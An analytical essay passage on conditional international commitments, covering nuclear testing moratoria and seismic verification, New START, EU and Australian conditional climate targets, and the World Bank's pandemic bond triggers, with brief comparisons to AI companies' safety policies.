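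OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards also allows, but does not require, OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if a rival is careless. The American record is only mildly reassuring about whether OpenAI would keep them, because the United States had more to lose than to gain by testing, whereas a company that drops an expensive safeguard saves money immediately.

### Threats to resume, 2025 and 2026

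On October 29, 2025, days after Russia announced trials of a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them constantly, using methods that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. In Lewis and Stein's view, later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. The energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

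Vladimir Putin replied on November 5 that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) but would respond if the United States or another party carried out a real nuclear test. The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States, which never ratified the treaty.

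Both statements were conditional, but Putin's condition was much clearer. The other condition, "an equal basis", could mean matching other countries' missile flights, laboratory experiments or explosions, and it depends on what those countries are doing in secret.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's undersecretary for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. When PISM, a Polish research institute, published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), no other government had confirmed the charge,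 though it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

The accusation matters politically because Trump needs a foreign test to match if he wants to justify a US test to Congress and allies. It doesn't change what the 1992 law allows, because foreign tests in 1998 had already lifted that law's restriction on US testing.

### What seismic monitoring can settle

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. This produces strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. Most earthquakes happen when two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and use the waves' arrival times at different stations to locate the source. Other stations sample the air for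 radioactive gases that may leak from a nuclear explosion.

The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide network of such stations. According to Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, the network can detect tests with a yield of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It can sometimes detect smaller tests at known test sites, where seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of old explosions. Liang cites an estimated detection threshold of a few tons or less at such sites.

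That day the network recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. American officials put the magnitude of the alleged test at about 2.75. A formula that seismologists derived from Soviet tests in hard rock gives the magnitude as 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 therefore corresponds to a yield of about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tons, though the formula is only a rough guide for explosions this small.

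The United States says that China muffled the explosion by "decoupling". In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits tightly against the rock, which carries the shock to distant sensors. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, explains that a decoupled bomb explodes inside a large chamber. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences review quoted by Liang, the best result on record, in salt, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, and the expected factor in rock is 20 to 40. Past tests at China's Lop Nur test site were in granite and other rock.

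| What might have caused a signal of magnitude 2.75 | Approximate yield |
|---|---|
| An ordinary underground test | 5 tons |
| A decoupled test in rock | 110 to 220 tons |
| A decoupled test in salt | 380 tons |
| A small earthquake | None |

The signal is therefore consistent with the American claim, but also with other explanations. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce, but cautioned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quoted its ambassador in Vienna as saying on February 11 that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Six days later Floyd gave a fuller account, saying that the events were too small for the network's data to establish their cause.

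The military benefit of a secret test also depends on its yield. According to the 2012 review, tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve a design. Secret tests with a larger military benefit are also more likely to be detected.

Inspectors could visit the site and look for a cavity or radioactive traces, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more countries, including both the accuser and the accused. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites in the meantime. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to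 visit each other's nuclear sites. On September 30, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests.

The moratorium was still publicly in place in autumn 2026. The Arms Control Association noted in October that no state was openly violating the treaty. Russia said in September that it still observed its voluntary moratorium, according to RT's *МИД* (2026), and its envoy in Vienna repeated in mid-November that it would respond if others resumed testing, according to RT's *Ульянов* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, so its reports are good evidence of Russia's promises but poor evidence that it keeps them.

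### The missile promise

A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019, as the United States was leaving the treaty, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. Russia dropped the promise on August 4, 2025, saying the conditions for it no longer existed.

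| Question | American account | Russian account |
|---|---|---|
| Who deployed first? | Russia, which had fielded the 9M729 cruise missile before it made the promise | The United States, which brought launchers to Denmark and the Philippines |
| Was the 9M729 a banned missile? | Yes, because it could fly more than 500 kilometres | No, because its maximum range was 480 kilometres |
| Do launchers brought in for exercises count? | They were there to train with allies | Yes, because they can fire intermediate-range missiles |

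NATO governments supported the American account of the 9M729, although much of the evidence is secret. If that account was correct, Russia was already breaking its promise when it made it, and a Western government that relied on the promise would have been accepting a Russian advantage. Russia also fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at Ukraine in November 2024. Three days before Russia dropped the promise, Putin announced that the Oreshnik had entered service.

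Russia's complaint has some substance too. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that the old treaty would have banned the American Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk missiles. The US military took the launcher to the Philippines for an exercise in 2024, and in February 2026 a Philippine general declined to say whether any were there. It also took launchers to Japan for an exercise in the autumn of 2025 and withdrew them in November. Putin had never defined "deployment", so anyone who wanted to call this a deployment could do so.

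If the American account is right, the promise never restrained Russia. Even if the Russian account is right, launchers in the Philippines could justify new Russian missiles only in Asia, because Putin had made the promise separately for each region. Russia could justify dropping it in Europe only by pointing to the exercises in Denmark or to American plans to station missiles in Germany.

Satellites can often spot a launcher, but they cannot show how far its missile can fly or whether a crew that came for an exercise intends to stay. A clause that counted any launcher as deployed after more than 30 days in a region would have removed the doubt about the crew's intentions. Establishing the missile's range would have required inspections or flight data that both sides accepted. Russia proposed mutual inspections in 2020, but by then NATO governments had concluded that the 9M729 was already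 deployed.

### The offer to keep New START's limits

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and was due to expire on February 5, 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer was unusually complete for a pledge because it named the other party, used limits that both sides already understood and set a duration. But it did not provide for inspections. Inspectors had not visited since 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

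Trump first called the offer a good idea, then let it lapse. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that experts should instead work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". DiNanno said a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and the growth of China's arsenal. China has resisted three-way talks since 2020, arguing that the two larger powers should reduce their forces first. The United States had therefore replaced a condition Russia could meet alone with one that also depended on China.

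Some restraint may have continued informally. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on February 11 that Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did. DiNanno indicated in his speech that the United States would expand its forces only if the president ordered it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no such agreement.

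If there was a deal, the talks it was meant to allow made little progress. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In October, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the only contact was occasional meetings on the margins of other events, according to RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

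Neither side is known to have gone far beyond the old limits. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) reported that in July Russia's envoy in Geneva acknowledged that the United States had not announced any increase in warheads, though he complained that it was ready to use its spare capacity, or room for more warheads on existing missiles. A country with 400 missiles that each carry one warhead and have room for three could add 800 warheads without building a missile or digging a silo, and satellites would have great difficulty seeing the change. Under the treaty, inspectors used to check by looking at the warheads on missiles they had chosen.

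Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told senators before the treaty expired that an informal arrangement could still be useful because it would spare the United States a rapid Russian buildup while it was trying to respond to China's. The administration could have accepted Putin's offer and still sought a wider treaty during the year. By refusing, it kept its freedom to expand the US arsenal, which matters most to a government that expects to need more warheads against China whatever Russia does.

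### Detection and politics

The ability to detect tests explains much of what governments were willing to promise. Kennedy limited his promise to tests that other countries could not hide. Detection explains less about how strict the limits were. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, although seismometers could already detect much smaller ones, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was yet willing to give up developing weapons.

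Detection also does not explain when restraint ended. The United States knew about the Soviet tests of November 1958 and the Indian tests of 1998, and did not test in response either time. The Soviet Union announced its return to testing in 1961, so no detection was needed. Large tests easily meet the requirement for prompt discovery in a repeated game, since seismometers record them within minutes. But the value each government placed on the other's restraint varied, and in 1961 and 1985 one of the two wanted to test more than it wanted the other to stop.

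The present moratorium has probably also lasted mostly for political reasons. The leading nuclear power benefits when nobody tests, and it has other ways to maintain its weapons. Monitoring helps by assuring each government that its rivals are not getting far ahead in secret. The dispute over 2020 shows how a hostile government can use the remaining doubt, but an administration that did not want to test could have seen the same faint signal and not responded, as Eisenhower did after two undoubted explosions.

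Poor detection matters more for warheads and missile ranges, because even a willing government would have trouble confirming that the other was keeping its word. Checking a rival's use of AI in its own research is more like counting the warheads under a nose cone than detecting an underground explosion, because the rival has to let inspectors in.

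## Climate targets that depended on other countries

In climate policy, governments have made conditional promises to do more, whereas nuclear moratoria were promises to hold back. Before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, the European Union and Australia each promised a modest cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 whatever other countries did. Each also promised a larger cut if others made similar efforts, but neither ever adopted its larger target.

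### The EU's offer of 30 percent

In March 2007 EU leaders made "a firm independent commitment" to cut emissions to at least 20 percent below their 1990 level. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007) also endorsed a 30 percent cut as part of a global agreement. This larger cut depended on other developed countries committing themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and on the more advanced developing countries "contributing adequately". Anthropic's policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, but the EU promised to make the larger cut if other countries did their part.

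The EU wanted to influence the coming negotiations. Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner, described the 30 percent cut as a benchmark for a worldwide agreement and the unconditional cut as an example to convince the United States and others, according to Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*. The EU had also made a conditional offer in 1997, before the Kyoto conference, when it proposed a 15 percent cut and ended up with a target of 8 percent.

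Skovgaard (2013), in *The Limits of Entrapment*, reconstructed the decision from official documents and interviews with eight senior officials. Poland and Italy doubted that the EU should set a high target that other countries might not match. But the EU had so often called itself a climate leader that they found it hard to object without looking hypocritical, a situation political scientists call entrapment. They also had little time, because the European Commission published its proposal on January 10 and environment ministers endorsed it on February 20, before most finance ministries could study the cost. Some people in the Commission feared that a split target would leave the EU stuck at 20 percent.

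### How to judge "comparable"

EU leaders did not define a comparable effort or appoint anyone to judge it, so the member states would have to agree on whether other countries had made one. The choice of base year alone could change their answer. The United States later pledged a cut of about 17 percent from its 2005 level, which was a smaller cut when measured from 1990 because its emissions had risen in between. The EU's emissions had fallen since 1990, partly because Eastern European industry shrank after communism.

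| Target for 2020 | Approximate cut from 1990 | Approximate cut from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, unconditional | 20% | 14% |
| EU, conditional | 30% | 25% |
| United States | 4% | 17% |

The American pledge was a fifth of what the EU had promised to do alone when measured from 1990, but slightly larger when measured from 2005. It fell short of the EU's conditional target on either measure, but an American negotiator could reasonably have argued that the EU was asking for more than it had itself promised so far.

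Judging whether China was "contributing adequately" was harder still. China pledged to emit 40 to 45 percent less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output than in 2005. If its economy tripled, a 40 percent cut in that ratio would let its emissions grow by 80 percent (3 × 0.6 = 1.8). Whether that was adequate depended on how fast its emissions would otherwise have grown and on how much a poorer country should be expected to contribute.

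In the 2007–08 session, the House of Lords Select Committee on the European Union considered whether the EU should automatically raise its climate target to 30 percent once there was an international agreement. Its *Thirty-Third Report* listed industry's need for predictability among the issues at stake. An automatic increase would have made it harder for a reluctant government to block the higher target, but somebody would still have had to decide whether the agreement qualified.

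### Copenhagen and the failure to move

By the time of the Copenhagen conference, EU governments agreed that other countries' offers did not meet the condition. Britain wanted to move to 30 percent anyway, before the conference, but most governments preferred to keep the offer in reserve to put pressure on countries outside the EU.

Seven European leaders discussed raising the EU's target to 30 percent during the last days of the Copenhagen conference. According to Skovgaard, the British, French and Spanish leaders wanted to raise it to break the deadlock. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, wanted the United States to improve its offer first. The Polish and Swedish prime ministers and the president of the Commission were opposed. The Commission also asked each government how many tonnes it could contribute to a 30 percent cut, but this produced no result. Meanwhile, the United States,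 China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated the Copenhagen Accord without the EU. After Copenhagen, countries increasingly chose their own pledges and reviewed the results together, instead of negotiating targets for one another.

No other government asked the EU to move to 30 percent, which suggests that the offer gave it little bargaining power. One reason may be that the extra cut was small. The EU produced about 13 percent of the world's emissions. Moving from the 20 percent target to 30 percent would have lowered its emissions from 80 to 70 percent of the 1990 level, a reduction of one eighth, or about 1.6 percent of the world total. A large emitter had little reason to make expensive cuts of its own in return.

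The economic crisis then made the higher target cheaper. In 2010 the Commission estimated that a 30 percent cut would cost little more than a 20 percent cut had been expected to cost in 2008. Supporters now talked less about influencing other countries and more about green jobs, cleaner air and lower fuel imports. Opponents answered that the EU would lose industry to countries with weaker rules, and that Copenhagen had shown that leading by example did not work. In June 2011 Poland alone blocked a joint statement that mentioned a 25 percent cut.

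Researchers disagree about how much the unmet condition mattered. Jordan, van Asselt and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the Paradoxes of Multilevel Governing*, think the EU would probably have adopted the 30 percent target if some other major emitters had offered similar packages. Skovgaard puts more weight on changes inside Europe, where the crisis took up leaders' attention and economic ministries had become more involved after a year of hard bargaining over how to divide the 20 percent cut.

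The two explanations are partly compatible. Merkel's position at Copenhagen supports the first, since a better American offer might have won her over. But Poland objected to how the EU would achieve the cut, and a better American offer would not have removed that objection. Even if the condition had been met, its vague wording would have let Poland argue that it had not been.

The unconditional 20 percent target survived because the EU had made it law in 2008. If the leaders had offered only a conditional 30 percent, Copenhagen would have left them with no target. But other countries knew they would benefit from the 20 percent cut whatever they did, so the EU could bargain only with the additional ten points. Its emissions in 2020 were about 31 percent below the 1990 level, although the pandemic accounted for part of the fall. The higher target was therefore probably more achievable than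 its opponents claimed.

### Australia's ladder of targets

Australia wrote much more detailed conditions and had an independent body, the Climate Change Authority, to assess them. The Authority, a statutory agency, reported to Parliament through the responsible minister. Its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) set out the government's conditions and tested each step. Some of the conditions refer to atmospheric concentrations of greenhouse gases, in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

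| Cut from 2000 level by 2020 | Main conditions | Authority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Not applicable |
| More than 5%, with no figure given | Clear targets from advanced economies and verifiable action by China and India; credible commitments from major emitters; clear rules for counting emissions and using carbon markets | Met |
| 15% | An international agreement; the world on track for 510–540 ppm; advanced economies cutting emissions to 15–25% below 1990 in total; substantial commitments from major developing economies | Unclear |
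| 25% | Global action capable of holding concentrations to 450 ppm; emissions peaking by 2020; advanced economies at least 25% below 1990; major developing economies at least 20% below their expected path | Not met |

The Authority found that countries had met the conditions for going beyond 5 percent, because every major emitter had set a goal for 2020 and governments had agreed on a system for measuring and checking progress. Several industry groups, including the Business Council of Australia, disagreed. They argued that major developing economies had not promised substantial restraint and that advanced economies had not matched Australia's commitments. The Authority thought these countries were acting, and it also replied that those requirements applied only to the 15 and 25 percent targets. The EU could not have replied as clearly to a similar objection, because its condition relied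 on one undefined word, "comparable".

It was unclear whether the numerical conditions for the 15 percent target had been met, because they depended on uncertain forecasts. Studies generally put the world on track for about 550 ppm, just outside the required range, but they relied on assumptions about what countries would do after 2020. Estimates of the advanced economies' total cut ran from 12 to 18 percent, and the condition required at least 15. The Authority accepted that different readers "legitimately might come to different conclusions".

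The Authority nevertheless recommended a cut of at least 15 percent. The law required it to consider factors besides the government's conditions, including the science, fairness, economic efficiency and what comparable countries were doing. Bernie Fraser, the Authority's chair, called the recommendation a responsible response in *Statement* (Fraser 2014). Australia could also carry over credit from beating its previous target, which brought the recommended cut to 19 percent (The Fifth Estate 2014).

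The government kept the 5 percent target, according to International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. The government had taken office the previous September and was already trying to abolish the Climate Change Authority. Australia had promised other countries only that it would announce by April 30, 2014, whether it would raise its target, so it could keep that promise by announcing that it would not raise it. The Authority survived and repeated in a later report that the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met.

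The government's refusal did not break the written policy. The policy said Australia would not go above 5 percent until certain conditions held, but it did not promise to go higher once they did. It also gave no figure for the next step, so even a government that accepted the Authority's finding could have chosen 5.1 percent. A stronger clause would have raised the target to a set figure, such as 10 percent, as soon as the Authority found the conditions met, unless Parliament voted against the increase within 60 days. A future Parliament could still have repealed the clause, but it would have had to do so openly.

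### Conditions that wait for each other

The Authority's review lists offers with the same structure from Norway and New Zealand. Norway promised a 30 percent cut from 1990 levels, and 40 percent if its conditions were met. New Zealand promised 5 percent, and 10 to 20 percent if its conditions were met. Australia's 15 percent target depended partly on the advanced economies' total cuts, which depended partly on whether the EU, Norway and New Zealand adopted their higher targets.

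Suppose four equally large economies each promise to cut emissions by 10 percent, or by 20 percent if the group's average cut reaches 15. If all four cut 10 percent, the average is 10 and none of them has to do more. If all four cut 20 percent, the average is 20 and every country's condition is met. Both outcomes are consistent with every promise. One country that raises its cut to 20 percent first brings the average only to 12.5, which is not enough to trigger the others' higher targets. In the laboratory contribution experiments, a computer solved this problem by selecting the largest set of compatible offers, but nobody in the UN negotiations had the power to do that.

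### Whether conditional offers persuade others

The EU hoped that its offer would draw stronger pledges from others. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) estimated that a cut by one major emitter would lower everyone else's costs and so widen the range of possible agreements, but apparently not by enough to significantly change any other country's policy. Domestic politics made agreement even harder by giving extra weight to powerful groups that stood to lose.

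A conditional offer might also work by changing public opinion abroad. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested this with more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries. Each person first chose a cut for their own country. Later they read about a hypothetical foreign pledge and chose again. Someone who had first chosen 40 percent might read that another country had pledged one of the following:

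- 30 percent, whatever others did
- 30 percent, plus 10 more if others agreed to the same
- 40 percent, whatever others did
- 40 percent, plus 10 more if others agreed to the same
- 50 percent, whatever others did

Only the last kind of pledge increased the cut that people wanted from their own country, and the increase was slight. The fourth kind, which most resembles the EU's offer, did not increase it. The second kind reduced it compared with an unconditional pledge of the same total. Aklin and colleagues suggest that a condition may make a country look less committed.

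In another experiment, people chose between possible pledges for their own country. Making the last ten points of the cut conditional increased support by around 5 percentage points when the total cut was large, but reduced support when it was small. A conditional offer may therefore be more useful for winning agreement at home than for persuading foreigners. About a third of respondents failed a test of their understanding of conditional pledges, but the main results held among those who passed. The larger limitation is that negotiators and interest groups may react differently from the public.

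Studies of real pledges are more encouraging about reciprocity. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target and revises it periodically. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) examined the targets updated for the 2021 Glasgow conference and found that countries strengthened theirs more when their closest political partners had submitted strong ones at Paris. This suggests that governments respond to each other, though close partners may also have faced similar pressures. Aklin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rowan in which countries became more ambitious when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners made stronger pledges.

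Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas*, compared countries' pledges with forecasts of what each country would otherwise have emitted. For the original Paris pledges, they used a forecast published in November 2014. They then divided the rest of the world's pledged cuts by those of the United States.

| Pledges | Tonnes pledged by others for each American tonne |
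|---|---|
| Original Paris pledges, for 2030 | 3.9 |
| Updated pledges, for 2030 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Long-term pledges, for 2050 | 7.0 to 10.8 |

These ratios do not show that American pledges caused the others. The United States produced roughly a seventh of the world's emissions, so if every country had pledged the same percentage cut, the ratio would have been about 6 even if no country had influenced another. Houser and colleagues also point to the order of events. The United States and China announced their targets together in November 2014, after nine months of private talks, and 151 countries had announced theirs by the start of the Paris conference a year later. But governments had agreed in 2013 to publish their targets before Paris, so many would have announced them anyway. The joint announcement avoided one weakness of the EU's offer, because neither country had to wait in public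 for the other to move.

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) argue that countries free-ride under the Paris Agreement because most national pledges are unconditional. They propose binding commitments that depend on each other. Aklin and colleagues, by contrast, count more than 120 countries with explicitly conditional pledges. Many of those conditions concern financial or technical help rather than matching cuts by other countries. Indonesia, for example, promised to emit 29 percent less than expected by 2030, or 41 percent less with international support.

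The failure of the EU's offer is weak evidence against the kind of commitment Heitzig and colleagues propose, because the offer was neither precise nor binding. A binding version would need a formula for setting the EU's cuts based on other countries' cuts. Governments would have to agree on a base year, how much to expect from poorer countries, and who would do the calculation. EU leaders reached agreement in 2007 partly by leaving those questions open.

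## The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in June 2017. Investors could lose up to $320 million if an outbreak met the bonds' conditions, so the bank defined those conditions in a 386-page prospectus. EU leaders could leave "comparable" undefined because nobody had to pay out as soon as other countries met the EU's condition.

The bonds financed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which the bank created after donors responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, said that such a fund could have mobilised $100 million months earlier, when the epidemic was a tenth as severe. In its launch announcement, the World Bank (2017) promised developing countries more than $500 million of cover.

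### How the bonds worked

Investors lent the bank money for three years and got it back with interest if no qualifying outbreak occurred. If one did, the bank gave some or all of the money to the world's poorest countries as grants. The bonds totaled $320 million, and insurers added $105 million through swaps, which are contracts with similar terms. Donors, mainly Germany and Japan, paid the premiums that compensated investors for the risk. The table combines figures from the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade publication's directory of such bonds.

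| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu and coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses and three other fevers |
| Premium to investors, per year | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Average loss that modellers expected, per year | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company in Boston, determined whether an outbreak qualified by applying the contract's formulas to case and death counts from the World Health Organization (WHO). Neither the bank nor the investors made that decision.

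| Condition | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 250 for a payout of $45 million, 750 for $90 million, 2,500 for $150 million | 250 in countries eligible to borrow from the bank |
| Spread across borders | At least 20 deaths in a second country | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries |
| Growth | Cases rising fast enough under the contract's formula | Cases rising exponentially in countries eligible to borrow |
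| Waiting period | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Quality of the count | Only confirmed deaths count | At least 250 cases, with more than 20% of all cases confirmed |

The PEF also had a much smaller "cash window", from which a committee of donors could pay for responses to outbreaks that did not meet these conditions.

### Ebola in the Congo

An Ebola epidemic began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. By December it had killed 296 people, more than the 250 needed for the first payout. But Artemis reported that the officially calculated payout was still zero, because the disease had not spread to a second country.

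The virus reached Uganda in June 2019, when the Congo had almost 1,400 confirmed deaths. Only a few people died in Uganda, far short of the 20 required. When *Global health futures?* (Erikson, 2019) described the bonds that October, more than 2,000 people had died and investors had lost nothing. Without the border condition, 2,000 deaths would have released $90 million if cases had grown fast enough. Erikson, an anthropologist, also points out that Kim had told an audience in 2017 that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola.

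The cash window paid $50 million towards this epidemic in 2019, after paying $11.4 million for a smaller one in the Congo in 2018. The committee could therefore partly make up for the main trigger's failure, but it had much less money to give.

In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan reply to critics that the bank designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries, so the trigger worked as intended. That is true, but the trigger was poorly suited to the facility's purpose. The bank's page on the *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* describes it as a way to help stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics. A condition that requires 20 deaths in a second country withholds the money until containment has already failed.

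### COVID-19

The contract counted COVID-19 from December 31, 2019, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond?*

| Date | Days since the start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | 0 | China tells the WHO about the outbreak |
| January 30, 2020 | 30 | The WHO declares an international emergency, which has no effect on the bonds |
| February 27 | 58 | Iran reports 26 deaths, enough for the border condition once the WHO publishes the figure |
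| March 24 | 84 | The 12-week waiting period ends |
| April 9 | 100 | News emerges that AIR's first report has found the growth condition unmet |
| April 16 | 107 | AIR's second report finds that cases met the growth condition from March 31 |
| April 27 | 118 | The committee divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| May 15 | 136 | Scheduled date for the bonds to pay out |
| September 30 | 274 | The last of the money has reached the countries |

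Under the contract, Class A lost 16.67 percent of its $275 million, or $45.84 million, and Class B lost all of its $150 million. Bondholders bore $132.5 million of the combined loss, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), and the parties to the swaps bore the rest. The 64 countries received an average of about $3 million each.

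The growth condition caused the last delay. Artemis suggested that China, which is eligible to borrow from the bank, had pulled down the total number of cases as its epidemic faded. If weekly cases fell from 4,000 to 500 in China while rising from 2,000 to 5,000 in the other countries, the total would fall from 6,000 to 5,500. A formula based only on the total would show no growth, even though cases had more than doubled outside China.

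Six weeks before AIR confirmed a near-total loss, some investors already thought one very likely. By March 2 they were offering as little as 5 cents on the dollar for the riskier bonds. The price barely moved after AIR's first report found no payout due, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

The bank emphasises that the trigger came early, when the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the world's total. Meenan answers in *The future of pandemic financing* that 59 of those countries had already reported cases, so the signs of a severe crisis were clear well before the trigger. The count may also have been low partly because these countries could test few people.

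### Late, complicated and costly

In an April 2020 article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Ritchie and Plant calculated that the bonds could not pay out until more than 14 weeks after an outbreak began. The waiting period was 12 weeks, the growth calculation took two more, and AIR then needed a few days. In 2014 the WHO had estimated the cost of an effective response to Ebola at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. By these estimates, the cost of controlling such an epidemic would have grown almost a hundredfold in roughly the time the bonds needed to pay out.

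In Financial Advisor's *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out*, Mukesh Chawla, a World Bank adviser, defended the bonds as a way to fill the gap between the first outbreak and large-scale aid. This is a reasonable use of insurance, but the PEF had promised in its brochure to pay "within days of an outbreak".

The growth formula was also so complicated that outsiders could not easily repeat the calculation. Madhav and colleagues note that the documentation and data were hard to obtain, which made people suspect that the contract was designed to avoid payment. Meenan adds that if the WHO's counts had followed a slightly different path, the bonds might never have paid out for COVID-19.

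In 2017, donors could expect to pay about $1.70 for each dollar of help. At the premiums in the first table, they paid about $36 million a year for cover that modellers expected to pay out about $21 million a year on average. Donors ended up paying $107.2 million in premiums, and the poor countries received $195.84 million. That result does not show that the cover was good value when donors bought it, and Ritchie and Plant compare it to winning the lottery.

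People usually accept such a price for insurance when they couldn't bear the loss themselves, but the World Bank could probably have found the whole sum in its own budget. Its yearly payments to countries had changed by more than $430 million in eight of the previous nine years. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) records that Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake".

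### What investors required

The bonds' defenders argue that private investors would not have put up money without strict conditions. Meenan writes that investors need a watertight, legally binding description of when they will lose their capital. Euromoney's *Coronavirus* points out that insurance pays only when an event meets its terms. By that standard the bonds worked, since they paid nothing for Ebola and the full amount for COVID-19, as the contract required. Investors are not known to have contested their losses.

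Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, was more critical of this bargain, writing that making the bonds attractive "meant designing them to reduce the probability of payout" (quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). The strict terms benefited donors as well as investors, because fewer payouts meant lower premiums.

Suppose dropping the border condition had raised the expected yearly loss on Class B by three percentage points, or $4.5 million. Class B investors charged about $1.50 for each dollar of expected loss, so donors would have paid another $6.7 million a year, or $20 million over three years. The change could have released $90 million for the Congo, but in most three-year periods the extra payments would have led to no additional payout.

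The bank probably had room to ask for looser terms. Jonas found that investors had signed up for twice as many bonds as were available, and the premium on the riskier bonds fell from at least 12.25 percent to 11.5 percent during the sale. Meenan also doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, since it made the bonds harder to understand and gave investors an excuse to charge more. The defence therefore explains why the conditions had to be precise, but it doesn't show that the bank needed these particular conditions.

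### Precise and discretionary triggers

A precise trigger settles in advance what people would otherwise argue about during a crisis. Nobody could dispute that fewer than 20 people had officially died of Ebola in Uganda. But writing a precise trigger requires guessing what the next disaster will look like, and the bonds' terms did not provide for an epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people almost entirely within one country.

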